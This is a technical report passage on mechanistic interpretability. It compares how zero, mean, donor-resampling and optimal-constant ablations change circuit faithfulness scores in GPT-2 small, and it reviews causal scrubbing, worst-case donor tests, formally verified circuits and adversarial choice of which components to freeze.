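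Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. This argument is plausible for whole mechanisms that never run, but it is less reassuring for GPT-2 small, where backup heads already take over much of the work when the main name mover heads are missing.

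They also limit the number of values they fit. In circuit tests, they fit one constant per component and use it at every token position except the first and along every frozen edge from that component. They reject separate constants for each edge partly because these might give the model extra computing capacity. Even so, a nearly empty circuit in GPT-2 small has about 19,000 fitted numbers, with 64 for each head and 768 each for the input and every MLP block.

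An empty control shows how much these numbers can achieve without any information from the prompt. When everything is frozen, the model has to give the same output on every prompt. The fixed distribution with the lowest KL loss is the average of the full model's distributions:

p̄(t) = E_x[p_M(t | x)]

On IOI this would spread probability over many names and rarely favour the right one. On greater-than it would probably favour late years, which are correct for most prompts, so a frozen model could often output a later year without using the first one. A researcher who reports accuracy with optimal constants should therefore subtract the accuracy of the empty circuit. But this subtraction would not expose the false mechanism in the invented model above, because the false mechanism succeeds there while the empty circuit fails.

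Optimal ablation thus gives the lowest possible loss, which answers a well-defined question about what the model could do. But a researcher who wants to know what the model does on ordinary prompts needs further evidence that the circuit works the same way when nothing is frozen. Li and Janson themselves say there may be no rigorous way to prove that one measure of importance is correct.

### No policy meets all four requirements

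The ratings below are this report's own, based on the arguments above, and the researchers cited may disagree with them. The ratings include clean values for comparison.

| Policy | Realism | Compatibility | Independence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean values | Yes | Complete | No, they contain the answer | No, every circuit passes |
| Zero | Only for units that are normally at zero | Poor if the model relies on constants | Yes | Can the circuit work without any contribution from the rest? |
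| Mean | Often not | Partial | Yes, if the researcher fixes the prompt set first | Can the circuit do the task, given what the prompts share? |
| Random donor | Yes | Poor when prompts differ widely | Yes | Does the circuit still work when the rest responds to an unrelated prompt? |
| Corrupted run | Yes | Partial, with a possible push towards a wrong answer | Yes, if the researcher fixes the pairs first | Can the circuit outweigh information from the altered prompt? |
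| Optimal constant | Not necessarily | As good as a constant allows, judged by the output | No | How well could the model do with only this circuit's information? |

Only clean values are completely compatible, so any informative test has to put the model in a state it would not reach on the clean prompt. The best way to depart from normal operation depends on what the researcher wants to know.

### Does a clear question pick out one value?

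Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, because tests with different substitutes require the circuit to do different jobs. They argue that in most cases no substitute value is clearly correct.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a clear enough question does have a correct ablation. For example, the reader said that someone who asks how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zeros, and someone who asks about typical behaviour should use values from a stated distribution. One of the paper's authors agreed and said they had been trying to make this point.

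The two positions are compatible if each question corresponds to exactly one policy. In that case, Miller and colleagues infer the task from the policy, and the reader does the reverse. The positions would conflict only if a clear question allowed more than one policy.

A research question often rules out some substitute values but leaves several that give different faithfulness scores. Suppose a researcher asks whether the IOI circuit can choose the right name, given that the model already has the information that a name comes next. Zeros could remove that information, so the researcher has a reason to reject them. Averages over ABC prompts, single ABC donors and optimal constants can all preserve it, but the manual circuit scores much lower with single donors than with the other two.

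The researcher could ask more precisely how the circuit performs when the rest of the model carries average information about names, carries information about other people, or has the most favourable constant values. Each of these questions picks out one policy, but only by describing it. The reader is right that a precise question settles the choice of policy, but choosing the question is then much of the decision.

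The choice of value can still be a reasoned one if the researcher has a purpose before running the test. Donors suit a researcher who wants to predict what happens when a component receives conflicting information, and optimal constants suit one who wants to remove part of a model and replace it with a constant. A researcher who only wants to know "the circuit for IOI" has no such purpose, so several values remain defensible.

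*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves in a simplified model that two interventions can give different results without either being wrong. One replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and its effect depends on how much the replacement changes the activation. The other edits the weights to remove the component's contribution, and its effect depends on the size of the activation on the original prompt. In one example, reversing the model's decision requires a total shift of 1. Replacing a single component's activation is enough, but removing any single component shifts the decision by only 1/2. A researcher who saw only the second result might conclude that no component mattered much.

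Grant and colleagues similarly argue that whether an unrealistic activation is harmless depends on the scientific claim being made, so no complete list of harmless ones can exist without giving some claims priority over others.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how sensitive the effects of attention heads are to the replacement values. It keeps its sets of heads fixed and compares the effects of removing them with the effects of replacing their values in each of two directions. It does not assume that one circuit will be correct under every intervention.

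## Tests that range over many substitute values

If there is no reason to prefer one substitute value, a researcher can require a circuit to stay faithful under many of them. This requirement can take at least four forms. In the table, ℓ(x, ã) is the KL divergence between the full model's output on prompt x and its output with the complement frozen at ã, and a(x′) is the complement's activations on a donor x′.

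| Requirement | What has to be small | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Average over donors | Average of ℓ(x, a(x′)) over x and x′ | Prompts and donors, drawn at random |
| Worst case over inputs and donors | Maximum of ℓ(x, a(x′)) over x and x′ | Every prompt and donor in a stated range |
| Worst case over what to freeze | Maximum over subsets S of the complement of the average ℓ, with only S frozen | The choice of S, while the rest of the complement runs normally |
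| Agreement across policies | Maximum of the average ℓ over a list of policies | The whole freezing policy |

An average can hide rare failures. If ℓ is 0.1 on 99 pairs out of 100 and 10 on the other, the average is about 0.2 and the maximum is 10.

### Causal scrubbing

Resample ablation with random donors is the simplest test of the first kind. *Causal scrubbing*, developed at Redwood Research, extends it to activations inside the circuit. The researcher must state which parts of the circuit matter and what each part represents, and the method then replaces every activation that this hypothesis allows it to replace.

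Its main example is a model that reads three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two answers. A further component, C, also feeds D but supposedly doesn't matter. One run might go as follows:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes.
2. Working back from the output, draw an input for D that has the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
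3. For A, draw an input that agrees with D's input about the first number, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, draw one that agrees about the second number, such as (2, 3, 6).
4. Give A only the first number from its input, and take the other two from a random input. Do the same for B with the second number.
5. Take C's activation from any input at all.
6. Compute D from these pieces, and compare the output with the right answer for the reference input.

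The score is the average over many such runs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as usual, even though its activations come from several unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis doesn't specify what the circuit's parts represent, the test can replace only activations outside the circuit, as in step 5.

The researchers applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They set 100% at the model's normal loss and 0% at its loss with shuffled labels. A hypothesis about which three heads matter, combined with an account of what two of them read, recovered 88%. Using an account of the third head instead recovered 84%, and using both accounts recovered 72%. The most detailed version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. On induction, a simple hypothesis recovered 35% and a refined one recovered 86%.

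False hypotheses can also score well. Suppose two components add errors e₁ and e₂ to the output, each with variance σ², and the errors have correlation ρ. In the normal model,

Var(e₁ + e₂) = 2σ²(1 + ρ)

If the method draws e₁ and e₂ from separate inputs, the correlation disappears and the variance is 2σ². When ρ is close to 1, that is about half the original variance, so a hypothesis that ignores the correlation can make the model look better than it is. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer can have the same effect. The researchers suggest letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that would change the score most.

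One of them later wrote that he was confused about what the percentages meant and could not tell whether a low figure indicated a wrong explanation or a mostly right one with minor omissions. Another researcher welcomed the method but worried that its standard for a circuit was too strict.

### Why the weight-sparse circuits use averages

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* bases its approach on causal scrubbing but tests its circuits using averages as the substitute values. It describes causal scrubbing as requiring that values that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable, and that an irrelevant node's value be replaceable with any value the node took during pretraining.

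To examine the first condition, they allowed each node in a circuit only two values, a low one and a high one. This often preserved performance, but the results were noisy. Some nodes carried more than two meanings, such as one that had different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

In early experiments, they found the second condition alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so they settled for the mean, which they defend with the arguments in the previous section. The mean is not quite the "strictly weaker" version of the condition that they call it, because it may be a value that the node never takes, and a circuit could then pass with every real value and fail with the mean.

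They concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and they expect that full confidence will ultimately require some variant of it. They also fit a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, and they are unsure whether this is principled in general. Their results therefore support a claim about how the circuits perform when the rest of the model is held at average values and the output is slightly corrected.

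### The worst donor

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran the first worst-case test of published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits by freezing edges at donor values. For each task, they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran all one million pairs.

In their main experiment, any corrupted prompt could be the donor for any clean one. In a second experiment, they matched donors to clean prompts as earlier researchers had. An IOI donor had the same place and object as the clean prompt, a docstring donor differed only in its parameter names, and a greater-than donor had the same event and century. The table shows the KL divergence from the full model.

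| Circuit | Donors | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model is certain of one answer to a prompt, a divergence of d means the circuit gives that answer a probability of e^(−d). A divergence of 0.59 corresponds to 55%, 5.15 to 0.6%, and 14.64 to less than one in two million.

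The IOI circuit scores well on average with matched donors, but its worst result is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In each of the ten worst matched pairs the researchers list, the full model predicted the recipient's name and the circuit predicted the giver's. The prompts were ordinary, such as one in which Jacob gives Stephen a necklace.

With unrestricted donors, six of the ten worst IOI pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, and a breakdown of all the pairs by object also shows high losses for these two. Judging by the usual gender of the names, all ten pairs also have a man giving something to a woman and a donor prompt that contains only men's names. The researchers do not discuss this pattern, but the frozen values may carry information about gender that conflicts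 with the right answer. If so, part of the loss is spoofing, and the losses may overstate how much the circuit is missing.

One donor accounts for seven of the ten worst docstring pairs. It comes from a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files", and it usually makes the circuit predict "file", which is not in the clean prompt.

The greater-than circuit was the most robust. Even in its ten worst unrestricted pairs, it gave the highest probability to the same year as the model did. The worst clean prompts have late years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers, while the donors always have years ending in 01. If the model spread its probability evenly over 95 to 99 and the circuit did so over 02 to 99, the divergence would be log(98/5), or about 3.0. That accounts for a large part of the maximum of 5.31, and uneven probabilities could account for the rest.

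Even in these tests, the results depend heavily on the range of donors. Removing the restrictions on donors multiplied the mean divergence by about 26 for greater-than, 9 for IOI and 3 for docstring. IOI also replaced docstring as the worst-performing circuit.

A sample may miss the true worst case. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 donors, so the researchers cautiously treat them as 1,000 independent draws when they calculate error bounds. With that many draws, the chance that none comes from the worst 0.1% of cases is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. High percentiles are easier to bound. For example, about 1,050 independent draws are enough to be 95% confident that the true 99th percentile is no higher than the sample's 99.5th percentile.

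### Certified circuits

Formal verification can cover every value in a range without sampling. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit patching-robust if, on each prompt x in a reference set,

‖F(x; a(z)) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ, for every input z in a continuous region

F(x; a(z)) is the output on x with everything outside the circuit frozen at its activations on z, and δ is the largest acceptable difference. The check uses a combined network with two copies of the model. One processes z and supplies the frozen values, and the other runs the circuit on x. A verification program then either proves that the outputs differ by at most δ throughout the region or fails to prove this.

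They searched for circuits in small image classifiers in three ways, using zeros, averages or the verifier to decide whether a component could be removed. The table shows how many of the resulting circuits were patching-robust and their average size in neurons or filters.

| Dataset | Robust, zeros | Robust, averages | Size, zeros | Size, averages | Size, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
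| MNIST (digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

All the verified circuits were robust because the search rejected any that were not. Their size is more informative, since they were about as large as the other circuits. A strict test could have forced the search to keep almost the whole model, which passes any such test because no components are left outside it to receive substitute values. Instead, the test mostly changed which components the search kept.

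A verified search took about 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, while the other two methods took a fraction of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so the worst case for language models still has to be estimated by sampling or optimisation.

### An adversary that chooses what to freeze

The tests so far freeze the whole complement at once, which allows errors to cancel. In the earlier example with a logit difference of 2(s₁ + s₂ + b), a circuit containing only s₁ matched the full model's output of 1 because s₂ and b (0.5 and −0.5) cancel. Setting only s₂ to zero changes the output to 0, and setting only b to zero changes it to 2, so either test shows that the circuit is missing something.

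In an online discussion of circuit pruning, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposed a test based on this idea. The researcher argued that with a large enough graph, a search can produce almost any behaviour from very few nodes by removing important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. To counter this, after the experimenter has chosen which nodes to keep, an adversary uses gradient ascent to choose which of the others to set to zero or their average and which to leave running, making the loss as high as possible.

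The adversary needs a restriction, because it could otherwise exploit random noise to make a faithful circuit appear unfaithful. Suppose that 100 components outside the circuit each add +0.05 or −0.05 to the logit difference, at random on each prompt. Freezing all of them at their average of zero typically changes the logit difference by about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. An adversary that could choose which components to freeze on each prompt would freeze only the 50 or so that were adding +0.05. This would lower the logit difference by about 2.5, which is most of the 3.56 that GPT-2 small averages on IOI.

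The proposed restriction requires the adversary to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts. Over 100 prompts, each component's average contribution is about 0.005 in either direction, and the best single choice lowers the average logit difference by about 0.2. If a component contributes consistently, the adversary can still remove its contribution on every prompt.

Parameter decomposition already uses this kind of test in training. It splits a model's weights into many simple subcomponents and tries to explain each output with as few of them as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts a subcomponent as fully unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same when it is removed completely or partly, alone or with any selection of other unimportant subcomponents. The method checks random selections. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and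 colleagues, 2026) used adversarial selections instead to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This work removes parts of the weights and does not freeze activations, so its results don't show how the published circuits would do on such a test.

A similar clause in the updated Halpern–Pearl definition requires the effect to persist even when only part of the contingency is in place. (The comparison is this report's own.) Both tests fix the substitute values first and then consider every subset of the variables that could take them. But the Halpern–Pearl clause concerns a single event that either happens or doesn't, while the adversary's target is an average loss over a batch.

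The clause also requires the effect to persist when variables on the causal path return to their actual values, whereas the adversary doesn't intervene on the circuit. This difference matters in the backup model from the section on contingencies. The clause rules out a circuit containing only the idle backup B, but the adversary can't, because the output is 1 whether it freezes A at 0 or lets A run.

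Leaving a node unfrozen is the same as adding it to the circuit. A circuit therefore passes the test for every choice of subset exactly when every larger circuit containing it is also faithful. A high ordinary score doesn't guarantee this. In the example with s₁, s₂ and b, adding s₂ raises the circuit's score from 100% to 200%.

Hadad and colleagues prove that robustness to values implies robustness to the choice of what to freeze if two conditions hold. The circuit must be robust over a region of inputs and over a region of complement values that includes the first region, and any two partial sets of reachable activations must also be reachable together. The second condition is demanding, since it rules out cases like the circle in the previous section, where real inputs produced each coordinate but never both together. Components that carry information about the same prompt will generally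 violate it, so a language model circuit could pass a worst-case test over donors and still fail against an adversary that chooses which subset to freeze.

### Agreement across policies

It takes less compute to repeat a test under several familiar substitution policies and trust only the results that hold under all of them. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that reports six kinds of check on a circuit, because the result of any single check depends on the substitute value.

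Such a rule could exclude most of the eight circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested. Suppose a circuit passes if its normalised score is within 0.15 of 1. Four of the eight then pass with averages, five with donors and all eight with optimal constants. Only the EAP-IG circuit for IOI and the 52-edge ACDC circuit for docstring pass with all three. The 0.15 cut-off is arbitrary, and more circuits would pass with a looser one.

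Agreement across policies is informative only to the extent that the policies differ. Li and Subramani got closely matching results from zeros and from averages taken separately at each token position, but they were freezing the circuit, where the two tend to agree anyway. Agreement between zeros and matched donors when freezing the complement would be stronger evidence, because those values tend to fail in different ways.

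Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because circuits can fail with zeros and with values from donors for different reasons, such as a missing constant or a weak signal. A rule that rejects every such circuit doesn't show why the circuit failed, so the separate scores are worth reporting along with the verdict.

### Circuits that need ordinary background conditions

The main objection to all these tests is that a true circuit may work only when the rest of the model takes ordinary values. In the constant model from the section on contingencies, B is always 1, so a circuit containing only A correctly identifies everything that varies, but it fails any test that includes B = 0. A was not a strong cause in that section for the same reason.

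A defender can reply that the range should include only normal values, as Halpern and Hitchcock require of a witness. This excludes B = 0, because B never takes that value. *Causal scrubbing* makes a related argument for resampling. Someone could test the claim that an activation is literally unused by replacing it with enormous numbers, which would break almost any model. But researchers usually want to test the claim that the activation carries no information relevant to the task, and its usual range of values is enough for that.

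This reply deals with missing constants, but it doesn't settle which values count as "normal". All the donors in the IOI experiment were ordinary sentences, yet the mean divergence was 0.59 or 5.15 depending on which ones could be paired. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the wider range by pointing out that the published account of the circuit makes no use of the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. That is a good reason to count the failures against the account as a complete description of the model, but a weaker reason to doubt that the circuit contains the main mechanism. The frozen values may also be pushing the model towards another answer, as they may have in the test of the sports circuit.

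One advantage of worst-case tests over a choice between single values is that widening the range of donors can't lower the maximum loss. A researcher can therefore start with closely matched donors, widen the range in steps and report where the circuit first fails. Zeros, averages and donor values can't be ranked by strictness in this way, because any of them can give the highest score.
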